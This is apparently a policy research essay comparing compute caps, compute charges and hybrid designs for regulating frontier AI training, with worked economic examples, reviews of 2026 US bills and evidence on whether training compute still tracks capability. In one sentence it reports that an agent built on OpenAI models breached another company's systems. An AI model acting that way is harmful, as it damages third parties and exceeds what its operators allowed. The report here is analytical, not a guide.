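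Now suppose officials know that the danger point lies between 4 and 5 units. The best cap is 4, which avoids the loss entirely. To avoid the loss with a charge, they have to set the rate at $3 million, high enough to keep the developer at 4 units after a good surprise. After a bad surprise, the same charge cuts the run to 2 units for no benefit. The cap is better by $2 million.

Better evidence about where a danger begins strengthens the case for a limit. If evaluators find that current models are just short of being able to help a novice build a weapon, a limit near current compute makes sense. Without such evidence, the belief that harm will arrive suddenly does not alone give a government much reason to prefer a limit over a charge.

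### Harm that cannot be undone

Lasting harm does not always favor a limit over a charge. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, yet Weitzman's 2018 paper reports that most of the economic literature strongly favors a tax on it. Emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of the accumulated total, so the harm from another tonne barely changes before the government can revise the tax rate.

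A single frontier training run can be large compared with everything before it. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, each year's record uses about three times as much compute as all earlier yearly records combined. A developer can therefore move far along the harm curve before the government revises its policy, which favors a cap if the curve is steep.

The choice between a limit and a charge also depends on how long surprises last. *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts in the Debate Over Price vs. Quantity* (Parsons and Taschini, 2011) finds that temporary changes in the cost of cutting emissions favor a price, while permanent ones favor a quantity limit. If a charge on compute stays the same for four training runs, a temporary surprise of +1 adds one unit of compute in total, while a permanent one adds four. The developer's extra gain is then four times as large, but if harm is proportional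 to the square of the accumulated error, the extra harm is 16 times as large. A chip shortage is temporary, but better training methods, which are a major source of surprises in AI, are permanent because developers won't forget them.

Irreversible harm also makes it valuable to wait for information. Consider a run that would earn $100 million but has a 20 percent chance of doing $300 million of irreversible harm to others. Tests over the next six months would reveal whether it is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the earnings to $90 million. Training now is worth $40 million to society on average. Waiting, and then training only if the tests find no danger, is worth 0.8 × $90 million, or $72 million. Economists call the difference of $32 million an option value. This value would be much smaller if the developer could train now and undo the harm if the tests found danger.

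A developer facing a charge of $60 million, equal to the expected harm, does better by waiting if it has no rivals and expects the government to drop the charge after good results. But if a rival would take the market in the meantime, the developer would earn nothing by waiting, so it would train now and earn $40 million after the charge. To stop it, the government would have to charge more than $100 million, which would effectively be a temporary ban.

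For a loss with no upper bound, such as human extinction, expected harm may be so large that no developer could pay a charge equal to it. Officials can set a limit without putting a price on the loss, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case results, described earlier, also support a limit. Officials still need to judge where the danger begins, because a limit doesn't protect against a danger that starts below it.

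### A few developers and a few large runs

With many firms, a charge has an advantage that the single-firm formula leaves out. Firms that get a lot of value from compute use more of it, those that get little use less, and their surprises partly cancel out in the total. For *n* similar developers, Weitzman's result becomes

advantage of the charge = σ²(*v* − *h*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)) / (2*v*²)

where ρ is the correlation between the developers' surprises, and *v* now describes how the industry as a whole responds. The table uses the case of steeply rising harm, with *h* at 3.

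| Number of developers | Unrelated surprises (ρ = 0) | Closely related surprises (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.76 |
| 100 | +0.49 | −0.70 |

If unexpected changes in the value of compute were unrelated across developers, five developers would be enough to make a charge better than a limit. But frontier developers buy similar chips, hire from one another and copy methods quickly, so a breakthrough at one soon raises the value of compute at all of them. When the changes are that closely related, a limit is better even with a hundred developers. A government can also get much of the benefit of sorting high-value from low-value uses under a limit by letting firms trade their allowances.

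The calculation assumes that harm depends on total compute. If harm depends instead on the most capable model anyone trains, averaging across developers does not help. With five developers whose surprises are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one gets a good surprise and trains a larger model than the regulator expected.

For large runs, a developer also often has to decide whether to train the next generation at all, rather than whether to use slightly more or less compute. The developer will go ahead unchanged if the charge is slightly below the expected profit, and cancel the run if it is slightly above. For much the same reason, Weitzman finds that quantity controls do relatively well when a firm has only a few production methods to choose from.

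### Learning between runs

Weitzman notes that the choice between a price and a quantity would not matter if a regulator could adjust its rule continuously and firms responded at once. The choice matters more the longer a mistake lasts. The 2018 paper considers a cycle of perhaps five to ten years, after which the government starts again with new information. If frontier compute grew fourfold a year, it would increase about a thousandfold in five years, so a rule that lasted that long would govern models very different from those regulators knew when they wrote it. Frequent revision improves both instruments, but it most improves the one that would have been the wrong choice.

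The government can also learn more about what compute is worth to developers from a charge than from a cap. In the first table's example, an official who sees a developer train 5 units at a charge of $2 million can work out that the surprise was +1. If the developer stops exactly at a cap, the official learns only that it wanted at least that much. Neither policy helps much in learning about harm, which takes tests, incidents and time.

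In Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis, evidence gained by waiting can change how to interpret evidence gained by scaling up. A side effect may appear only after people have used a technology at a given scale for long enough. An evaluator might pass a model on release and discover a year later that its users had come to rely on it in a dangerous way, which would cast doubt on earlier tests of similar models. If developers have built several more generations by then, the discovery comes too late. This is another reason for the adjustable cap described earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one that a regulator unable to commit in advance would have no reason to abandon.

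Going slowly also delays learning. The same paper concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal.

### Which risks have which shape

Felipecalerof matches hard caps to catastrophic misuse and misalignment, where harm may arrive suddenly, and taxes to unemployment and other social harms, which should grow more smoothly. This is a reasonable first guess, though misuse needs to be split into narrower categories.

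Harm from fraud and routine cyberattacks probably grows smoothly with models' ability and number of users, so a charge suits these risks better than a cap. Attacks that could kill large numbers of people may depend on a few missing skills. If so, expected harm would rise steeply as models acquire those skills, then level off. One of Weitzman's examples of a sharp bend is the level of offence that just overcomes a given defence. A cap is most useful just before the steep rise. Once several developers have passed it and someone has published a model with the skills, a cap on larger runs prevents much less harm.

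The case for a limit is strongest for loss of control. The harm could be sudden and permanent, and the abilities that make it possible, such as planning and working without supervision, are also ones that customers pay for. However, a cap on compute doesn't set the level of danger. Gan examines a rule that holds the danger at a fixed level and lets the delay vary. In his scenario, this requires a delay of 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Limits on research compute fix the delay and leave the danger uncertain. A rule that restricts developers to older models for their research delays development by up to a year. If safety research achieves nothing, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the minimum compute shares described earlier.

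Gradual disruption, such as job losses, fits a charge best. Workers and institutions adapt, and Weitzman expects curves of this kind to flatten over time as people find substitutes. However, the disruption depends more on how widely companies use AI than on how large the training runs are, so a charge on training would affect job losses only indirectly. Felipecalerof therefore proposes a tax on use that rises with the model's capability.

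Almost none of these curves has been measured. According to Faivre and Cen, it is hard to separate jobs lost to AI from ordinary productivity growth, or to forecast which abilities attackers will exploit, and estimates of catastrophic risk are "inherently speculative".

Developers' plans and revenues give some evidence about *v*, but *h* depends on two uncertain links, from compute to capability and from capability to harm. Harm could rise steeply with capability without rising steeply with compute, because capability grows slowly as compute increases. If expected harm follows a power law in compute, each extra operation does more harm than the last only if ten times the compute brings more than ten times the harm. If it brought only five times the harm, *h* would be negative, and a charge would be better unless profit and danger were strongly correlated. No published estimate shows whether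 harm from frontier training rises fast enough to make *h* positive.

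## Designs that combine limits, charges and other tests

A government that does not know how steeply harm rises with compute can combine a cap with a charge. It can limit compute and sell developers extra allowances at a set price. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence analyzed the economics of such combinations for pollution in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976).

### A cap with a price ceiling and floor

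In Roberts and Spence's scheme, the regulator issues a limited number of allowances, each permitting one unit of pollution. A firm pays a fixed charge for each unit it emits beyond its allowances and receives a smaller fixed payment for each allowance it leaves unused. No firm would pay more for an allowance than the charge, or sell one for less than the payment, so the charge acts as a price ceiling and the payment as a price floor.

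Leaving aside the cost of running it, the best mixture does at least as well as the best cap or the best charge, because both are special cases of it. The scheme is an ordinary cap when the price ceiling is too high for anyone to pay and the floor is zero, and an ordinary charge when the ceiling equals the floor.

The developer from the previous section can illustrate this. One more unit of 10^25 FLOP earns it 6 − *q* million dollars after computing costs and does *q* million dollars of harm to others, where *q* is the number of units already in the run. A surprise that only the developer sees then raises or lowers the value of every unit by $2 million, with equal probability. With these numbers, the best cap (3 units) and the best charge ($3 million per unit) are equally good. The table shows net benefit, which is the developer's earnings minus the harm, in millions of dollars. The last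 column adds a sudden loss of $20 million if a run exceeds 3.5 units.

| Rule | Units after a bad or good surprise | Average net benefit | Average with the sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 3 | 3 or 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Charge of $3 million | 1 or 5 | 9 | −1 |
| Cap of 3, ceiling of $4 million, floor of $2 million | 2 or 4 | 10 | 0 |
| The same, but no run above 3.5 | 2 or 3.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Cap of 1 | 1 or 1 | 5 | 5 |
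| Cap of 1, ceiling of $4 million | 1 or 4 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

With a price ceiling and a price floor, the developer buys a fourth unit after a good surprise. After a bad one, it uses two units and returns the third for $2 million. Both amounts are exactly ideal if harm rises smoothly, but only because the example has two possible surprises and the rule has two prices.

The price ceiling is most valuable when officials have set the cap too low. With a cap of 1 unit, society loses $5 million of the $10 million it could have gained. If the developer can buy units beyond the cap for $4 million each, the loss falls to $0.5 million.

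William Pizer tested the idea on climate policy in *Combining Price and Quantity Controls to Mitigate Global Climate Change* (2002). In his simulations, the expected gain from the best carbon tax was about five times that from the best cap. A cap with a price ceiling did about as well as the tax, and even a poorly chosen ceiling greatly improved on the cap alone. But climate damage rises gently over the period such a policy covers, so selling extra permits at the ceiling price does little harm.

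The last column shows what happens when harm is sudden. After a good surprise, the developer pays $4 million for the unit that causes a $20 million loss. Preventing this would require a ceiling of at least $4.5 million, or $6.5 million if the good surprise were twice as large. No fixed ceiling is safe if officials cannot say how much a run might be worth to a developer, and a race between developers can push that value very high.

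A second, absolute limit of 3.5 units solves the problem and gives up only about $0.1 million of benefit when harm is smooth. Officials can set it correctly only if they know roughly where the danger begins.

### A layered limit on research compute

The blogger felipecalerof proposes a charge on compute that rises up to a hard limit. The rule would apply to all the compute a company uses for research and development in a year, because its main purpose is to slow the search for better methods. According to an estimate for one laboratory in one year, final training runs used only about a tenth of research compute, so a limit on single runs would leave most of that search unrestricted.

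The yearly cap on research compute is meant to address the sudden dangers described in the previous section. Nobody knows at what capability these begin, so felipecalerof wants to limit the speed of progress and give evaluators time to catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. Below the cap, companies pay a progressive tax, which starts at a level high enough to spare small firms. The tax is meant to address more gradual harms, which society can adapt to if it has time.

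A separate cap on single runs stops a company from putting its whole yearly allowance into one enormous model. It also takes effect sooner, since a limit on research brings benefits only in the medium to long term. Safety work can raise a company's research cap if the company wins approval for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it can manage the faster progress safely.

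This example uses invented numbers to show how the layers interact. Suppose a company uses *Q* units of research compute a year, where each unit is 10^26 FLOP and costs $100 million. This compute is worth $1 billion × ln(*Q*) a year to the company. The tax starts at 4 units, and its rate rises by $20 million for each further unit. The cap is 10 units, or 15 with an approved safety case. The table gives the company's most profitable *Q* as research becomes more valuable.

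| Value of research | No rule | Tax and cap | Tax and cap, with an approved safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Doubled | 20 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Quadrupled | 40 | 10 | 13.7 |

At first, only the tax limits how much compute the company buys. As research becomes more valuable, the company buys more despite the tax, until it reaches the cap. Felipecalerof counts this gradual increase as an advantage because it releases some of the overhang that builds up under a fixed cap, but acknowledges that it also weakens the restraint on the company.

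The example also shows that an approved safety case does not always benefit the company. It is worth about $310 million a year in the bottom row but nothing in the two rows above, where the tax already keeps the company below the ordinary cap. A government that wanted to reward safety from the start could also give approved companies a lower tax rate. It would have to expect that a company willing to spend $310 million on safety might spend as much on winning over the assessors.

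Felipecalerof lists several other problems, most of them with counting compute. Research compute is harder to count than a single training run because it is spread over many experiments, failed runs and the generation of artificial training data. Companies track their own compute carefully, and an official could check a company's research total by subtracting the compute that serves customers from all the compute it owns. A dishonest company could still report research compute as serving customers. The cap on single runs helps here, because a very large run is harder to disguise. Even an honest company would find some uses hard to classify, such as an internal model used partly by the finance department. Felipecalerof would count any compute that a company controls and whose outputs benefit its research.

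Companies could also split themselves up to avoid the tax. In the example, a company that uses 10 units owes $360 million. Three affiliates that each used a third of that amount would owe nothing, unless the law added their use together.

Limits on each company also restrict only the leading companies. Others can keep growing until they reach the same cap, and all of them can still learn from published research and from rivals. A government might therefore need to cap the whole field, and would then have to decide how to divide that cap among companies.

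### Allowances that companies can trade

One way to divide a total is to let companies buy and sell shares of it, as they do in carbon markets. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a market for the electricity that companies use to run finished AI models. It leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi think a blanket cap on development would be unrealistic and would damage research. They want the market to cut emissions, reward efficiency and help smaller companies compete.

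A public body would give each company free allowances according to a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

allowances = *O* × *B* × *C*

*O* is the company's output, measured in FLOP. *B* is a benchmark for the power each FLOP should need, and *C* is an adjustment, normally 1, that officials could raise for a company using clean energy or lower for one with a past violation. A company that needs 20 percent less power than the benchmark can sell a fifth of its allowances or save them for a later year. A company that needs 25 percent more must buy more allowances or cut its computing by a fifth. Companies that exceed their allowances face harsh penalties. Bornstein and Bedi would give away the allowances because they fear companies would otherwise move abroad.

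Their economic model predicts how much a company computes once allowances have a price:

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

Here *x* is the amount of computing, *a* is the running cost per unit, *b* is the price of an allowance for one unit, and *k* measures how quickly extra computing reduces a model's error. If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, a company uses 10 units without an allowance market. An allowance price of 0.03 cuts that to 5. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies provably use less computing under their system.

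The size of the cap does not appear in the formula. A company that receives 4 free allowances buys 1 more, and a company that receives 12 sells 7, but both use 5 units. The model assumes a fixed positive price, so the proof shows only that companies buy less of something when it costs more. In a real market, the price would depend on how many allowances officials issued. If they issued more than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero, and so would the reduction.

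The allocation formula also does not cap total computing. A company exactly at the benchmark gets enough allowances for whatever output officials credit it with, and its allocation grows as the company grows. Bornstein and Bedi expect a falling benchmark to reduce the number of FLOP. But if the benchmark and every company's power use per FLOP both halve, each company can perform as many FLOP as before.

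Carbon trading relies on each tonne doing the same harm whoever emits it. Electricity use comes fairly close to meeting this condition, apart from differences in how clean the power is, but training compute does not meet it. Suppose ten companies each hold allowances for 10^26 FLOP of training and the leader buys them all. The total stays at 10^27 FLOP, but it now goes into one run ten times larger. With the scaling exponent used earlier, that run's loss is about 11 percent lower than any of the ten could have reached alone. Trade would tend to concentrate compute in this way, since the leader often has the most to gain from another large run. Felipecalerof rejects cap-and-trade mainly for this reason, noting that a FLOP of frontier research is not interchangeable with one at a startup.

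Local air pollution raises the same difficulty. If one factory buys its neighbors' permits, the people living beside it breathe all the pollution those permits allow. A regulator can respond with exchange rates, such as requiring two allowances for every operation beyond the first 10^26 in a run. Setting the rate requires an estimate of relative harm, which nobody has for AI. A cap on single runs is easier and blocks the most worrying transfers, though the leading developer could still buy extra research compute and find better methods faster.

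Bornstein and Bedi also mention a refundable deposit, a mixed design that needs no market. A company would pay before releasing a model and get the money back with interest if the model had caused no safety problems after a set period. Suppose the deposit is $50 million and good safeguards cut the chance of an incident from 10 percent to 2 percent. The safeguards would then save the developer $4 million on average, whereas a charge on compute would be the same with or without them. But a deposit refunded after two years does nothing about a danger that appears in the third.

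### Tests that combine compute with money

Recent US proposals mix instruments in a simpler way, by using money as well as compute to decide which companies have duties.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal rules should cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a test based on capabilities might make more sense. Anthropic later told Reuters that a draft bill it was showing to lawmakers represented the proposals in its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

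The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, has three tiers. Only the upper two have financial criteria, and both include a company's affiliates and use a 36-month lookback period.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
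| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass an independent audit each year, register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute post, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

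Three imaginary companies show where the tests differ. Their revenue and spending are yearly and have stayed the same for three years.

| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | Anthropic's test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Covered | Lowest tier only |
| Efficient commercial developer | 5 × 10^25 | $800 million | $600 million | Covered | Not covered |
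| Small newcomer | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million | $300 million | Not covered | Lowest tier only |

The case of the rich laboratory has already changed the bill's drafting. The June discussion draft set a revenue threshold for frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so this laboratory would have had no duties under it. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the July bill for closing this gap, but the bill closes it only for the lowest tier. The laboratory spends $6 billion in three years and is still exempt from the framework and audit requirements until its sales pass $50 million. Anthropic's test avoids this because a developer can meet it through either revenue or spending.

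The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover a developer that trains efficiently enough to stay below the Act's compute threshold, however dangerous its model is. Such developers may not be rare. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The bill's reporting and framework requirements also apply only to models above the threshold, so even a company in the top tier could release a powerful model below it without publishing a report.

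Under the bill, officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them. When raising them, officials must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The Canary Institute said in its post that it planned to ask the sponsors for a power to lower the compute threshold, among other changes.

Anthropic's test does not cover the small newcomer, whose model is four times the size of the efficient developer's. Its $500 million and $1 billion thresholds would exempt a company that spent everything it had on one large run. The newcomer's $900 million of spending over three years also falls just short of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. The bill counts spending on security and evaluation toward that tier's threshold, so a company near the threshold could stay below it by cutting its safety budget. Neither test would cover a small, specialised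 biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, bases coverage on money alone. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached another company's systems. The bill would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that agent used, because the model would not have met the revenue test. The cost test also exempts larger runs as computing gets cheaper, since $100 million buys a run twice as large when the price halves.

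### Complexity, discretion and delay

Officials must set another number for each layer they add. A plain cap needs only one, while Felipecalerof's design needs a starting tax, a rate of increase, a research cap, a higher research cap and a cap on single runs, along with a plan for changing them all. In the first example of this section, the mixture was worth $1 million more than the best cap or charge. With a surprise half as large, it would be worth only $250,000 more, and would be worse than a simple rule if it cost more than that to run.

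Hybrids also give officials more discretion, particularly when they require a judgment about safety, such as whether a safety case is good enough. A government could use that power to favor one company over another. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the limits described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could go to court.

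Anthropic offers lawmakers options that would restrict the agency more tightly, such as letting it act only through lawsuits or only on a fixed list of violations. One item on the list is a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or its outside evaluator. With this list, the agency could not act on its own assessment, so it would have to wait if both the developer and the evaluator missed a danger.

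Automatic rules reduce officials' discretion. Felipecalerof suggests circuit-breakers that trip when a measurement passes a set level, or a schedule that applies unless officials override it. These respond faster than a committee, but they depend on measurements that may not indicate danger any better than FLOP does.

Delays to regulation start in the legislature. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft, which was split into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September the act was still waiting for a hearing. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Tech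 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the revised text was still unpublished ten days later.

The more complex duties would also start last. If the July version became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until the end of June to write licensing rules for verifiers. If they licensed the first verifier six months after that, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029. If frontier compute grew fourfold a year, it would by then be 32 times its level at the start of 2027. The duty to publish a report with each new frontier model depends only on the FLOP count, so it could start before these steps were complete.

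## Whether training compute still tracks capability

Most of the designs described so far start by measuring training compute, even when they also use financial criteria or tests. This measure is useful only if the models trained with the most compute are usually the ones that most need watching. Critics have doubted this since 2024 and now have better evidence.

### The case against counting compute

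Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made an early version of the argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. She expected fixed thresholds to fail, and preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes and used with other measures of risk.

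Compute is also an unusual basis for regulation because companies would like to use less of it. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post by AI policy writer Dean Ball in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares compute with the size of a bank, which US law uses to set how closely the bank is supervised. Some banks may stay small to avoid extra duties, but companies generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, so developers try to use less of it even when no law rewards them for it.

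Ball later developed the argument with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They accept that laws often rely on proxies, but think training compute is becoming a worse one. In 2024, many people expected OpenAI's next frontier model to use far more training compute than GPT-4. OpenAI instead released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, the similarly small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

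Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could watch the few companies with enough chips, and roughly predict how good each new model would be, only while capability depended mainly on the scale of pretraining. If other methods work as well, more companies can reach the frontier, and regulators no longer have a short list of developers to follow. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold doesn't fully solve this, because the Commission has to know which models to look at.

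Caputo also took seriously reports that gains from pretraining were stalling. Leading models already used about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion. This argument now looks weaker, since OpenAI's pretraining improved rapidly in 2026. But the legal problem arises whenever other sources of capability grow quickly, even if pretraining still helps.

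### Pretraining and capability since 2022

OpenAI's models show that capability can rise substantially without a matching increase in pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Transformer cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. This was partly because chips were scarce. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, by one estimate, and a 10^27 FLOP pretraining run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them.

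Capabilities progress sped up in the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup came in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to scores on four measures and checks which curve best predicts scores left out of the fit. It finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four, and Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models like o1.

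"Twice as fast" depends on the scale, however. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same thing. Ten points near the top of an index might be a larger or smaller improvement than ten near the bottom. The order of the models is more reliable, and it is enough to show that GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-4 despite a similar pretraining loss.

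The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR put the acceleration at four to ten times, and measures of capability showed no equivalent jump.

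An official who tracked only pretraining compute would have seen little growth while capability gains were accelerating, then a surge in compute with no matching surge in capability.

The cause of the 2026 surge matters to regulators because a compute threshold can detect extra compute but not better methods. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the surge mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI's help with the research. The LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had spare compute to use. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

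The loss figures are weak evidence of how much compute was used, because the estimate depends heavily on the scaling exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year would take roughly 45 times as much compute if methods stayed the same. Compute for the largest runs grows only fourfold a year, so most of the fall would have to come from better methods or saved-up compute. But OpenAI measures loss on its own code, where the exponent may be different. If it were 0.1, the same fall would take only about 6.7 times as much compute, and ordinary growth could explain most of it.

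### Anthropic's disclosure

The most direct evidence against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is Anthropic's statement, mentioned earlier, that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below it, many of them considerably, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), reports that Anthropic clarified that the total includes post-training. The models therefore didn't fall below the threshold just because Anthropic left reinforcement learning out of the count.

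Kaplan's comparison of older Claude models shows how much a developer can improve a model after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI achieved the same ten-point gain between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by pretraining a much larger model. The two companies' scores are only roughly comparable because Anthropic tested the models in different configurations.

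Even if most of Anthropic's models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, as the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26, and that methods developed since would allow a model of the same level at about 10^26. If that is right, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the strongest models when they first appear, but it misses strong models just behind them and will soon miss new models as good as Fable 5.0.

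Anthropic's disclosure is much less damaging to the EU's threshold of 10^25, because a model just below the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York still exceeds the EU's almost tenfold. The disclosure therefore shows that the two states' thresholds are too high to cover every frontier model, but not that compute is useless for choosing which models to examine.

### Compute that a training count misses

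Some of the compute counted in a model's official total improves its abilities far more than its share of that total would suggest. In an article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compare GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. The extra training likely used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Together with longer reasoning before each answer, it raised the score on a test of graduate-level science from 48 to 77 percent and on hard competition mathematics from 50 to 95 percent. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

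Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics contest from 10 to 71 percent, using a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A developer whose pretraining used 80 percent of a legal compute threshold could add reinforcement learning in the same proportion and stay below the threshold, at 96 percent.

This problem could shrink as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10 percent of pretraining compute, it would catch up in four to seven months. Developers can't sustain that rate for long, but once they use large amounts of compute in both stages, a law that counts both will capture it, though it will still treat every operation as equally useful.

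Distillation can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and most rules count only the student's compute. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance on language tasks with 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26 FLOP model would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold now in law. DistilBERT was a small model for simple tasks, so the ratio for a frontier model is probably less favorable.

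A rule could add the teacher model's compute to the student's, but the teacher may belong to a different company in a different country. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods, through distillation or in other ways. A Chinese developer's FLOP count leaves out the American compute that reduced how much its own run needed.

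Defenders of thresholds can answer that a regulator who examined the teacher already knows roughly what the student can do. This answer works if the teacher was above the threshold and the regulator can act on the findings. It helps less if the student's developer publishes the parameters without the safeguards that applied to the teacher.

Developers and users can also make a model more capable by using more compute after training ends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect by giving AI agents increasingly large token budgets for the same tasks. It compared the models' time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from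 about 2 hours to 14. About 8 percent of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 50 million tokens take about 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. An attacker could pay for that much compute, and no training threshold would cover it.

AISI's results also give some support to regulating training. Newer models gained more from a larger compute budget than older ones did, so how much a user gains from extra compute still depends on training. Extra compute helped mainly on tasks where an agent could check its own work, such as coding and mathematics. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

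### How fast a threshold would have to fall

The earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months now looks slow. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models on one scale of capability, even when developers had tested them on different benchmarks. Comparing the compute behind models at the same level, they found gains in efficiency of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 4.6 months:

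compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today / 6^*t*

The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column shows a threshold that rises fourfold a year to keep pace with the largest runs.

| Years from now | Needed if methods improve sixfold a year | Needed if it halves every nine months | Threshold that follows the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
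| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
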